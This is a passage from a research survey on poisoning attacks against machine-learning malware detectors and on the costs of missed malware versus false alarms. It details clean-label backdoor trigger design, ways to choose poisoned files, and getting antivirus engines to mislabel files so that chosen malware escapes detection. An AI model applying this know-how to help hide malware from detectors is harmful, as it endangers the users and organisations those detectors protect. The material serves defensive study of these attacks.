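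The 2016 paper proves that the ranking survives some uneven errors, provided that they are most common among truly ambiguous files and become rarer towards both extremes, and that the two error rates meet a further condition on how they differ. In a test with handwritten sixes and sevens, the researchers concentrated wrong labels on the ambiguous images in this way. With 16% of the training labels wrong, a simple linear model still classified 98.7% of new images correctly, compared with 99.6% when almost none were wrong. Accidental errors by antivirus engines may roughly follow this pattern, but an attacker has no reason to concentrate wrong labels on ambiguous files.

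They also show that if the two error rates are equal for each file and below one half, a cut-off of 0.5 remains correct whatever the pattern of errors. At any other cut-off, the right correction differs from file to file, which limits the result's use for detectors that must avoid false alarms, since these usually operate well above 0.5. With a true cut-off of 0.9, for instance, a file with no labelling errors needs a learned score of 0.9, while one with an error rate of 10% needs only 0.82.

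*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* shows how much damage labelling errors can do when they are concentrated in one kind of malware. The researchers used automated tools to alter real Windows malware so that detectors would miss it. If another detector then labels this malware for a training set, the alterations may fool that detector too. To test the effect, the researchers added altered malware as 0.1% to 20% of the training data, varied the share labelled "benign" from none to all, and trained boosted trees on EMBER's features for each of the 99 combinations.

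Before poisoning, the trees missed 26.1% of altered malware that they had not seen in training. They missed 92.8% when altered malware labelled "benign" made up 0.5% of the training set. The F1 score on ordinary files remained 0.996, so a vendor that tested only ordinary files would not have noticed the increase in missed malware.

If the classes were about equal in size, the wrong labels affected only about 1% of the malware. If they had been spread at random across the malware, q would have been about 0.99p, too small a change to matter. But they were all on altered malware, where a was close to 1. The same tools altered the training files and produced the test files. The classifier therefore probably learned to treat traces of the alterations as signs of a harmless program, which is the kind of rule a backdoor attack teaches on purpose.

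The same files improved the detector when their labels were correct. In this dataset, altered malware generally became easier to catch when no more than 10% of the added files had the wrong label. When 20% or more did, the detector missed more altered malware than it had before the files were added, however many were added. This is surprising because at 20%, four out of five labels were still right. The detection threshold may explain it. If the researchers used the same threshold here as elsewhere in the paper, 0.871, then by the formula altered malware would score about 0.9 with a tenth of its labels wrong and be caught, but about 0.8 with a fifth wrong and be missed. In that case, a lower threshold would recover much of the loss at 20%, though not when all the labels are wrong.

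The size of the jump may not carry over to commercial detectors. The training data covered only 17 malware families, with many similar files, and the unpoisoned classifier caught only 27.5% of the malware in the paper's other dataset. On that more varied dataset, an unpoisoned classifier missed 72.9% of altered malware, so poisoning had less room to do harm. Wrong labels still raised the miss rate when they were common enough among the added files.

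### Earlier experiments and differences in measurement

*Automated poisoning attacks and defenses in malware detection systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) compares random with crafted poisoning, using three models trained on 16,000 Android apps and three types of attacker. The weak attacker knows nothing about the training data and adds files with random features and false labels. The strong attacker knows which features the detector uses and can manipulate some of them in the training data. The sophisticated attacker can manipulate nearly all of them, until malicious and harmless apps look almost the same. The table gives the share of malware that each model missed.

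| Model | No attack | Weak attacker | Strong attacker | Sophisticated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.9% | 8.6% | 49.8% | 62.6% |
| Random forest | 2.5% | 5.6% | 41.8% | 55.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.4% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 45.4% |

Each model lost fewer than four points under the random attack and between 22.8 and 57.7 under the crafted attacks. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier and can add features at will, so the last column is closer to a worst case than a forecast. They describe their strongest attacker as a practical upper bound. They also report misses and overall accuracy without holding the false positive rate fixed, so their figures are not directly comparable with AndroVenom's.

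If the false positive rate is not held fixed, poisoning can raise the detection rate and false alarms together. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) trained eight types of model on a collection of 216,352 Windows files and flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels in each class at random. The detection rate of their random forest rose from 54.1% without flipping to 60.2% with 10% flipped and 61.7% with 20%, because the forest flagged more files, both malicious and benign. With 20% flipped, its precision fell from 98.8% to 68.8%, and the number of false alarms for every 100 malicious files in the test set rose from fewer than one to about 28.

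With equal error rates in both classes, the formula leaves the cut-off at 0.5, and a flexible model with unlimited data should lose nothing. Most of these models lost accuracy, though, some erratically. The support vector machine's detection rate fell from 85.9% to 31.2% with 10% of labels flipped, then rose to 60.4% with 20%. Aryal and colleagues did little tuning, and several models were unreliable before any poisoning. The decision tree, for example, classified 99.96% of its training files correctly but only 59.7% of the test files. One line of the results also gives an impossible F1 score of 73.25 for a precision of 25.89 and a recall of 31. The study supports the general point that random label errors can do harm, but its individual figures deserve little weight.

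No type of model resisted mislabelling best in every experiment. Nearest neighbours, which classifies a file by the labels of the most similar training files, withstood the crafted attacks of Chen and colleagues better than the other two models. But in the Windows experiment, its detection rate fell from 96.3% to 81.2% after random label flips of 10%, since a few false labels among a file's neighbours can change its classification. Boosted trees lost the least among the three models that used Drebin's features in AndroVenom, yet they were also the model whose miss rate for altered malware rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. They could tolerate false labels scattered across many kinds of benign app, but not consistent false labels about one kind of malware.

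## Can poisoning hide chosen malware while overall scores stay normal?

Poisoning can do this in laboratory tests. Researchers have hidden about 97% of the malware that carried a planted trigger, while the detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The strongest results come from experiments where the attacker could edit a file's features freely. The attack usually weakens when the altered files have to run as programs. A newer attack needs no trigger and doesn't alter the malware, but it relies on antivirus engines mislabeling files. On VirusTotal, its designers got enough wrong verdicts for harmless files but not for malware.

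### How a backdoor forms

In a clean-label backdoor attack, a detector learns a false rule from correctly labelled harmless files that carry a trigger. The rule is similar to the one a detector learned from the altered, falsely labelled malware at the end of the last section.

The attack works best if the trigger is a rare combination of features. Suppose 10 malicious and 10 benign training files already have the combination, so it is no evidence either way. If the attacker adds it to 6,000 other benign files, the malicious share of files with the combination falls from 50% to about 0.2% (10 in 6,020), and the model can reduce its training error by treating the combination as a sign of harmless software. If 20,000 files of each class already had the combination, the same 6,000 files would lower the malicious share only to about 43%.

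The attacker adds the trigger combination to harmless files in the training data, where it otherwise rarely appears. Although these files are correctly labeled, the model learns to treat the combination as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker can then add it to malware, which the model becomes more likely to classify as harmless.

Correct labels make the attack harder. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poisoned program keeps its ordinary benign features, so a detector that already classifies it as harmless will learn little about the trigger from it. Detectors that output a probability commonly train on logistic loss. Under this loss, a file labelled benign pushes the model's score for it down, with a strength equal to the probability of malice the model currently gives it. Compared with a harmless program rated at 0.02, one rated at 0.60 pushes 30 times as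 hard, and malware falsely labelled benign and rated at 0.98 pushes 49 times as hard. An attacker who cannot use false labels can therefore gain a lot by poisoning harmless files that resemble malware.

### The first clean-label attack on malware detectors

Severi and colleagues applied this attack to malware detection. Their main experiment used EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, half of them benign, and two detectors: boosted trees and a neural network. To choose the trigger, they used SHAP, which splits a model's score for a file into a contribution from each feature. They picked features that strongly influenced the model's classifications and gave them values that were rare or that did not push the score toward either class. They took all of these values from real benign files.

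The table shows how much malware the boosted trees still detected when it carried the more effective kind of trigger. It includes only malware that an unpoisoned model detects, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Poisoned training files | Trigger with 4 features | 8 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (0.25%) | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
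| 6,000 (1%) | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With 1% of the files poisoned and an 8-feature trigger, the trees detected only 2.8% of the malware that carried the trigger. Their accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 points, and their false positive rate rose from 1.12% to 1.16%. A larger trigger could work with far fewer poisoned files. A 16-feature trigger with 1,500 poisoned files hid slightly more malware than an 8-feature trigger with 6,000.

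The attack worked less well on the neural network. With a 16-feature trigger of the same kind, the network detected 21.0% of the malware after 3,000 poisoned files. Adding more poisoned files weakened the attack, raising detection to 36.8% with 6,000 files and 53.8% with 12,000. With a 128-feature trigger, 6,000 poisoned files reduced detection to below 2%.

Knowing less about the detector weakened the attack fairly little in these tests. A 16-feature trigger computed on the neural network still reduced the trees' detection of malware carrying the trigger by about 82 points at 1% poisoning. When the attacker had only a fifth of the training data, the result changed by about 4 points. However, the attacker always knew which features the detector used and could set any of them to any value found in a benign file.

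### When the altered files have to work

An attacker has less freedom when editing a real program. Most of EMBER's features come from hashing, and an attacker would struggle to work backwards from the desired values to a program that produces them. Severi and colleagues discarded these features, which left 35 that they could edit directly. Some of those depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. After removing features with such conflicts, they had 17.

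The attack lost much of its strength, as these results for the boosted trees at 1% poisoning show.

| What the attacker can change and knows | Trigger-carrying malware still detected |
|---|---|
| Any features (trigger of 8), full access to the model | 2.8% |
| 17 editable features, full access to the model | 55.8% |
| 17 editable features, can only query the model | 44.6% |
| 17 editable features, trigger computed on another model | 54.5% |
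| As above, with 20% of the training data and a less conspicuous trigger | About 89% |

The results in the second and third rows are the reverse of what we would expect, since an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who can only query it. Severi and colleagues describe the query-only attack as slightly weaker. The 55.8% comes from their tests of defences and may reflect less favourable runs, so differences of ten points in this table mean little. The attacker in the last row has two handicaps, but the less conspicuous trigger probably explains most of the loss. That trigger uses values that already occur together in many benign files, and the classifier still detected 83.2% of the malware even when the attacker had full access to the model.

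More poison could make up for the lost features. At 2% poisoning, the attack with 17 features was about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

The researchers also altered real programs, 100 harmless and 100 malicious for each of the two detectors. With the trigger for the boosted trees, the alteration failed on about a quarter of the files, nearly always because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. The altered harmless programs all stayed harmless when run in an isolated environment, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware still behaved maliciously, depending on the trigger. That left 47 usable malware files out of 100 with one trigger and 44 with the other.

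If 47% of existing malware can carry the trigger and still work, and about 44% of that malware gets past the trees, the attack would hide roughly one file in five. This estimate is rough because the two measurements used different files, and files that survive the alteration may be easier or harder to hide than others. It also assumes that the attacker starts with existing malware, but Severi and colleagues note that someone who writes a new program can design it around the trigger.

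The attack also worked on other file types. The researchers used a 30-feature trigger against a random forest that classifies PDF documents. At 1.5% poisoning, the classifier detected 21.1% of the malicious documents that carried the trigger. Against Drebin's linear model for Android, they only added entries to the list where an app declares the hardware and permissions it needs. At 2% poisoning, the model detected 42.9% of the malware with the trigger.

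### Better poison instead of more poison

Severi and colleagues chose the harmless files to poison at random. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, argue that this wastes most of them. In their view, a poisoned file should differ from other benign files in the features the model normally relies on, so that the model cannot classify it correctly without using the trigger. The trigger should also use values that few other files have, because changing how the model classifies files with those values barely reduces its accuracy on the rest.

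They tested this on a neural network with EMBER's features. After training with 30 poisoned files, or 0.01% of the benign training files, the network detected only 0.2% of malware carrying a 4-feature trigger. It detected 49% to 60% when the triggers came from the methods of Severi and colleagues, with the same number of carefully selected files. A small trigger was less effective on Android, where each feature is only present or absent. With 10 poisoned apps, the network still detected 53.4% of malware with a 4-feature trigger, 4.8% with 16 features and 0.5% with 32.

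Tian and colleagues also measured what each trigger does to an unpoisoned detector. The less conspicuous triggers, which use combinations common in benign files, reduced its detection rate on EMBER to 43.9% with 4 features and 19.3% with 16. On Android, the 32-feature version reduced detection to 1.1% without poisoning and 2.8% with ten poisoned apps added. Such a trigger mostly works as ordinary evasion. The Toronto group that attacked drift detectors found the same with some of its changes to malware. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger fails on a clean model.

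Without poisoning, the network in the EMBER experiments still caught all malware that carried the most effective triggers, which were the rare-value triggers of Severi and colleagues and the 4-feature trigger that Tian and colleagues designed.

The attack still worked on neural networks when the attacker could make only limited edits, even when the attacker had to work from a different dataset. But when Tian and colleagues edited only 16 Windows features and attacked boosted trees with poison designed on a neural network, the attack was relatively ineffective, even with thousands of poisoned files. They attribute this to the trees' if-then structure.

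More recent evidence suggests that tree-based models are vulnerable when the attacker knows them well. Xin and colleagues report that *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the clean-label attack by poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared poisoning these files with poisoning random ones, using boosted trees on two editions of EMBER. They poisoned 1% of the training set and let the attacker change 17 features in the older edition and 19 in the newer. The table shows what share of the malware caught by the clean model got past the poisoned one.

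| Dataset | Values in the trigger | Random harmless files | Malware-like harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 2018 edition | Rare | 77.7% | 97.9% |
| EMBER, 2018 edition | Balanced between frequency and low influence | 69.7% | 98.9% |
| EMBER2024, 64-bit Windows | Rare | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| EMBER2024, 64-bit Windows | Balanced between frequency and low influence | 15.4% | 99.0% |

On the newer data, choosing files at random was almost useless, while choosing malware-like files raised attack success by more than 80 points. This is expected with logistic loss if the model already scored most benign files close to zero. Accuracy on clean files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0% in every test on the older edition.

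The two studies of boosted trees may not contradict each other. Tian and colleagues tested an attacker who had neither the detector nor its training data, whereas Utomo and colleagues gave the attacker both. They also changed lists of numbers without building any programs, so some of the malware might stop working if it carried these triggers. Results with randomly chosen files also varied a lot. The 77.7% in the first row has a standard deviation of 14.5 points over three runs.

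Finding harmless files that resemble malware requires knowledge of the detector's features and a supply of such files. Xin and colleagues make them instead. They alter harmless programs, without changing what the programs do, until the detector rates them as more suspicious, and then add the trigger. The attacker needs to see the detector's scores but not to know how it works. The target is a neural network that reads raw bytes and that its vendor regularly updates with new files. In their experiments, altering the programs first made the attack much more effective than using the trigger alone, especially when the attacker could add only a little poison.

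According to Xin and colleagues, *Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack Against Static Malware Detection* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) draws on universal adversarial perturbations for its trigger. A universal perturbation is a single change that helps many different pieces of malware evade a detector. A trigger based on one could hide some malware even without poisoning, so comparing the poisoned model with a clean one is especially important for this kind of attack.

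### Hiding only the attacker's own malware

All these triggers are meant to hide any malware that carries them. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. A backdoor that works for all malware also changes the model more than the attacker needs. The researchers therefore designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits shared by the attacker's own malware family.

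A linear detector could not learn to let a trigger hide only chosen malware families. It scores an app by adding up the weights of the app's features, so adding a trigger whose features have a combined weight of −2 lowers any app's score by 2, unless the app already had some of those features. The trigger would hide all malware that scored less than 2 above the threshold, whatever its family. A neural network can give a feature a different effect depending on which other features are present.

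The attacker uses a local copy of the detector to search for a trigger that balances four aims. The attacker's own malware should pass when it carries the trigger, other malware with the trigger should still be caught, harmless apps should still be classified as benign, and the trigger should be small. Yang and colleagues gave the first aim five times the weight of each of the next two. The attacker then adds the trigger to randomly chosen harmless apps, which keep their correct labels.

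They tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The detector was a neural network that used 10,000 of Drebin's features. They trained it on about two thirds of the apps and poisoned about 100 of those apps (0.1%). The table shows five of the ten families they tried to hide.

| Protected family | Apps in the family | Features in the trigger | Success for this family | Success for other malware with the trigger |
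|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Across all ten families, the attack hid 74% to 98% of the protected malware that the clean model would have caught. The F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model. Fewer than one in a thousand harmless apps with the trigger became false alarms.

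The backdoor was more selective for some malware families than for others. Cussul and Tencentprotect have much in common with other Android malware, so a trigger that hid them also hid many other families. The trigger failed to hide some Airpush apps, which usually had many malicious features that a small trigger could not outweigh. When the researchers put more weight on hiding this family, success rose from 74.2% to 90.8%, but the trigger also hid 42.3% of other malware, up from 12.3%.

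Yang and colleagues then tested the attack under harder conditions on three of the families. An attacker with only 10% of the training data hid 95.0% of Mobisec and 75.0% of Leadbolt, but 49.4% of Tencentprotect. Changing the design of the attacker's local model made little difference. In another test, the attack hid at least 88% of each family even when the detector's training data included about two thirds of that family's apps, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malware. A vendor that already knows a family well may therefore still be vulnerable to a backdoor for it.

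Keeping the apps working weakened the attack less here than it did on Windows. The researchers built the trigger from pieces of code taken from harmless apps, and found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Adding a piece of code usually adds other features too, and the researchers counted these as part of the trigger. The success rate was 92.5% for Mobisec, 79.1% for Leadbolt and 92.0% for Tencentprotect. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that Drebin's features only record whether something is present, so an attacker can add code without having to give a file a particular size or date.

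The study split its apps into training and test sets at random, not by date. This keeps concept drift out of the results, but a real attacker would have to prepare the trigger for malware that vendors have not seen yet, which may differ from earlier versions.

An attacker can also try to hide a single file. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) used three added sections as a simple trigger that does not interfere with a program. They poisoned the harmless files most similar to the chosen malware and repeated the attack for 23,400 malware samples from EMBER. The table gives the average share of the training set they had to poison.

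| Detection rate the attacker wants to reach | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| At most 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Even at 8.7% poisoning, the trees' overall accuracy on the test files fell only from 97.9% to 97.1%. But at that rate, hiding one malware file takes about 52,000 poisoned files in EMBER's labelled training data. Shapira and colleagues estimate that a fully successful attack in practice would take a few million uploads. They suggest that an attacker could instead put the trigger into a popular software library, so that other developers would spread it in their programs. This might supply enough files, but the attacker could not choose ones similar to the malware, and the attack was weaker in the experiments without that selection.

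### Hiding malware without a trigger

With a backdoor, the attacker has to add a trigger to the malware before releasing it, which may break the malware. Targeted poisoning without a trigger avoids this. The attacker adds training files that have similar features to the chosen malware but are labelled benign, so that the detector classifies the unaltered malware as benign.

Shapira and colleagues tried this against whole families with a method from image recognition. To make a poisoned file x from a harmless file b and a piece of malware t, they look for the x that minimises

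‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here, f is the model's internal representation of a file. The first term is small when the representation of x is close to that of the malware. The second is small when the features of x are close to those of the harmless file, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the search succeeds, the file added to the training set still resembles harmless software, but the model represents it much as it does the malware.

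The attack targeted 234 families from EMBER, one at a time. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the boosted trees' detection of the targeted family fell from 95% to 47% on average. It fell to 39% when the training data contained no correctly labelled files from that family. However, accuracy on all test files also dropped from 98% to 95%, a loss that a vendor would probably notice. The method also changes features without ensuring that a working program could have them.

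False labels make the task easier. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *Jigsaw Puzzle*) presents Bi-Iocane, an attack that obtains false labels from antivirus engines. Many engines still rely on signatures, so changing a few bytes in the right place can reverse their verdict. A learned detector usually combines information from the whole file, so such a small change has little effect on its features. The attacker modifies a copy of the malware so that the engines label it benign, then adds many slightly different versions of that copy to the training data. Their features are nearly identical to the original's, but their label is "benign". In the notation of the last section, the error rate a(x) is close to 1 around the target and unchanged elsewhere.

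The attack also works in the other direction, by getting altered copies of a harmless program labelled malicious, as Lan and colleagues did on Android. Unlike their attack, Bi-Iocane doesn't require knowledge of the detector's features.

Yang and colleagues used 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious, and labeled them by running 13 antivirus engines themselves. A file counted as benign only if all 13 engines passed it. They trained eight detectors. Some used summary features like EMBER's, others read raw bytes or sequences of program instructions, and two treated each file as an image. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign files that all eight detectors had classified correctly when trained on clean data. The researchers added copies of all 60 to the training data at once.

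| Altered copies per target | Poisoning per target | Poisoning in all | Malware that passed | Harmless files flagged | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

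With 100 copies per target, the detectors misjudged an average of 92.08% of the unaltered target files. The copies made up 0.06% of the training set for each target and 3.7% for all 60. A smaller test suggests that 0.06% is a fair figure for an attacker with only one target. When the researchers poisoned the data only for WannaCry, a well-known ransomware program, five copies caused four of the eight detectors to miss it, and 100 caused all eight to miss it.

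The detectors differed most when little poison was used. With five copies per target, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% against one of the image-based detectors to 85% against the other. The general type of detector therefore did not determine how well it resisted the attack.

Performance on ordinary files barely changed. The clean detectors had an average F1 score of 97.43%. The largest average loss in any setting was 0.15 points, in a test with labels from Microsoft Defender alone. With labels from all 13 engines, the loss was at most 0.12 points.

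The 92.08% success rate covers only targets whose copies had already fooled the engines, so it doesn't reflect the difficulty of getting the wrong labels. Individual engines let through between 83% and 99% of the altered malware. If their errors were independent, only about 28% would get past all 13. The true share is probably higher because engines that use similar patterns tend to fail together, but an attacker who wants to hide one particular file could still fail to get it mislabelled. Getting a harmless file labelled malicious is easier under the researchers' rule, since one engine's verdict is enough.

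The experiment also assumes that dataset builders collect the copies. The copies do not have to run, because they only serve as training data, and the malware that the attacker later releases is unaltered. The limits that weakened the backdoor on Windows therefore do not apply. But the attacker has to submit close copies of the malware before using it, which gives vendors a chance to study it first. It is also unclear how many copies a commercial training set would require. Keeping the share at 0.06% in a set of 20 million files would take 12,000 copies. Fewer might be enough if the copies mainly compete with the few files that closely resemble the target.

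Yang and colleagues tested the labelling step on VirusTotal with 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malware files. The alterations raised the average number of detections for the harmless files from 0 to 25.9, which is enough to count as malicious in many datasets, although not in EMBER. For the malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4. A file with 29 detections would still count as malicious in most datasets, and EMBER would leave it unlabelled. Neither result is the false "benign" label the attacker needs, so the attack on malware has worked only with labels from engines that the researchers ran themselves. They estimate that fooling all of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines would still require changing only a tiny part of each file, but they have not demonstrated such an attack.

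## Is a missed piece of malware costlier than a false alarm?

A missed piece of malware usually costs more than a false alarm. In two cost models from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, a miss costs about 28 times as much. But most files are harmless, so a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss malware, and over a year its false alarms can cost more in total than its misses. A single false alarm can also do more damage than most misses if a security product automatically removes a file that many computers need.

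### What each error costs and who pays

A missed detection is commonly seen as a security failure, and a false alarm as only a waste of resources. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) take this view of detectors built into computer hardware, which pass every flagged program to a second check in software. The second check can clear a harmless program, but it never examines malware that the detector missed. The argument is weaker if there is no second check, or if that check also examines unflagged programs. The researchers add that many false alarms may lead operators to distrust the detector and disable it, after which it would miss all malware.

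| Error | Possible harm | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Stolen data, ransom, lost work, repairs | The owner of the machine and people whose data it holds |
| False alarm that an analyst reviews | Up to an hour of work, less time for other alerts | The organisation that employs the analyst |
| False alarm that blocks or deletes a file | Software that stops working, sometimes a machine that won't start | The user, the maker of the software and the antivirus vendor |

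The worst intrusions are extremely expensive. In March 2026, attackers broke into the medical device maker Stryker and reset more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries, which stopped production and shipping for days. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives describes the case in *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) but does not trace the attack to a file that a detector missed.

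False alarms also cost the vendor money. According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), one customer's report can require a lot of engineering and support work, and some false alarms cause data loss or make a system unavailable.

### Cost per error and cost per year

The cost ratio is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *AI ATAC 1*, assume that an undetected piece of malware does $1,000 of damage. A false alarm costs $35.05, made up of $35 for half an hour of an analyst's time and five cents to store the alert. The cost ratio is therefore about 28.5.

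They also estimate that the detector on one computer sees 50,000 files a year, of which 1.16% are malicious. That makes 580 malicious files and 49,420 benign ones. With these figures, the errors cost

580 × (1 − TPR) × $1,000 + 49,420 × FPR × $35.05

per year, where TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If the detection rate falls by one percentage point, the detector misses 5.8 more malicious files, at a cost of $5,800. If the false positive rate rises by one point, it raises 494 more false alarms, at a cost of about $17,300. One extra point of false alarms therefore costs as much as three lost points of detection, even though each miss costs 28 times as much as each false alarm.

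At Drebin's original detection rate of 94% and false positive rate of 1%, missed malware would cost $34,800 a year and false alarms about $17,300. If the false positive rate were 2%, the two costs would be almost equal.

### Beyond the Hype

Three years earlier, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Hype*, had applied a similar model to four commercial products. Two ran on the user's computer, one using signatures and one using a learned model. The other two used learned models to examine files as they crossed the network. The researchers tested all four on 2,554 malicious and 982 benign files. The malware included 403 zero-days (programs no vendor has seen before) and 199 polyglots (files that work as more than one file type).

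The products detected only 34% to 55% of the malware, and none detected any polyglots. But at least 95% of the files that each product flagged were malicious.

In this model a false alarm costs $70.05, for an hour of work, and responding to a real detection costs another $280. Malware does more damage the longer it runs:

damage after t minutes = $2,000 × 2^(−(15/t)²)

Malware does about $4 of damage if the product catches it after 5 minutes, $1,000 after 15 minutes, and about $1,680 after 30 minutes. Undetected malware costs the full $2,000.

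The researchers scaled the results to a network of 1,000 computers that handles 125,000 files a year, again with 1.16% malware. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars. The two middle columns are calculated from the study's average cost per file, and the total also includes licences and upkeep.

| Product | Malware detected | Cost of false alarms | Cost of malware | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
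| Signatures, on the computer | 34.2% | 0 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Learned, on the computer | 33.9% | 0.26 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| Learned, network, static | 55.2% | 0.55 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| Learned, network, dynamic | 54.3% | 0.06 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| Hypothetical detector that flags nothing | 0% | 0 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| Hypothetical detector that flags everything | 100% | 8.65 | 0.51 | 9.20 |

Flagging every file catches all the malware immediately but costs three times as much as flagging none. The real products show the same effect on a smaller scale. The static network product caught 21 percentage points more malware than the signature product, which saved about $500,000, but it also raised about 7,900 false alarms, which cost about $555,000.

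That second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 63 false alarms in the test. All 63 were on 32-bit Windows programs, and the researchers had deliberately included harmless utilities that another tool often misclassified. On ordinary files, the static product would probably have done better.

The cost of malware also depends on how quickly a product detects it. The dynamic network product took 17 minutes on average to raise an alert, and much of the damage was done by then. Each piece of malware it caught still cost about $1,080, more than half the cost of a miss.

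### AI ATAC 1

The second evaluation was part of a US Navy competition and used 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Bridges and colleagues placed each file on a fresh virtual machine, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited again. They calculated yearly costs for six products that run on the user's computer. Malware caught before it ran cost almost nothing, because they assumed the product would quarantine it without an analyst's help.

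| Product | Malware detected | Yearly cost of malware | Yearly cost of false alarms | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1, learned | 44.8% | $324,760 | $6,755 | $332,499 |
| Tool 2, learned | 46.8% | $309,439 | $1,628 | $311,636 |
| Tool 3, learned | 50.6% | $286,835 | $1,143 | $291,279 |
| Tool 4, learned | 45.8% | $328,837 | $624 | $332,505 |
| Baseline 1, signatures | 48.7% | $356,681 | $173 | $357,422 |
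| Baseline 2, signatures | 64.9% | $204,886 | $381 | $206,263 |

False alarms make up at most 2% of the total cost here, because the products flagged only 0.01% to 0.39% of the benign files. Baseline 1 caught more malware than three of the machine-learning tools but cost the most, apparently because it analysed files only after they had started running.

The later study halves both the time that analysts spend on each alert and the maximum damage, so its cost ratio is still 28 and does not independently confirm the earlier study's.

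### How much depends on the assumed damage

Small changes in the assumed damage can change which product looks best. In *Beyond the Hype*, the signature product is the cheapest if undetected malware does between about $300 and $2,300 of damage. Above that range, the static network product is cheaper. *Beyond the Hype* assumes $2,000, so a figure about 15% higher would have favored the static network product. If the damage is close to zero, the cheapest choice is to detect nothing, because responding to malware costs more than leaving it alone.

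The ranking also changed when Bridges and colleagues assumed that zero-days, polyglots and malware imitating advanced attackers do more damage than ordinary malware. If such files make up more than a few percent of malware and do much more harm, the learned products save a lot of money. The signature product caught 3.5% of the zero-days, while the learned ones caught 40% to 55%.

In *AI ATAC 1*, the learned tools start to beat both signature products if 1% of malware (six files a year) consists of zero-days that can each do about $35,500 of damage. The choice between products therefore depends on how much damage six files out of 50,000 might do, which nobody has measured well.

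The yearly totals deserve less weight than the comparisons between products. Bridges and colleagues consider their own totals high and describe the model as a worst case. It assumes that every computer encounters new malware, but in practice a product that has identified a file on one machine can block it on the others. The earlier study assumes 125 files per computer each year, all crossing the network, while the later one assumes 50,000 files on each computer. This 400-fold difference greatly changes the totals, but not the balance between misses and false alarms.

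That balance depends on the share of malware. Both studies take the 1.16% figure from 2017 work by Li and colleagues. If the true share were a tenth of that, one extra percentage point of false alarms would do as much harm as losing 30 percentage points of detection.

Surveys of companies give much higher costs for malware. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen and Wright, 2020) cites a Ponemon Institute estimate of $4.5 million per attack. That figure is too high for a typical missed file, because it would mean that a detector that missed half of 580 malicious files a year caused $1.3 billion in losses on a single computer. The survey probably covers attacks serious enough for companies to notice and investigate. MacQueen and Wright treat the relative weight of misses and false alarms as a subjective choice that they cannot estimate from data, so they test a range of values.

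Poisoning makes averages even less reliable. An attacker who hides one chosen piece of malware probably expects to gain more from it than from an average file, so the damage from missing it could be far above $1,000. Similarly, an attacker who wants to cause false alarms can choose a harmless program that many people need.

### The McAfee update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update that made its antivirus program mistake a core Windows file for a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, identified the file as svchost.exe on machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Microsoft (2010) warned that computers became unstable after the program quarantined the file. Many restarted repeatedly.

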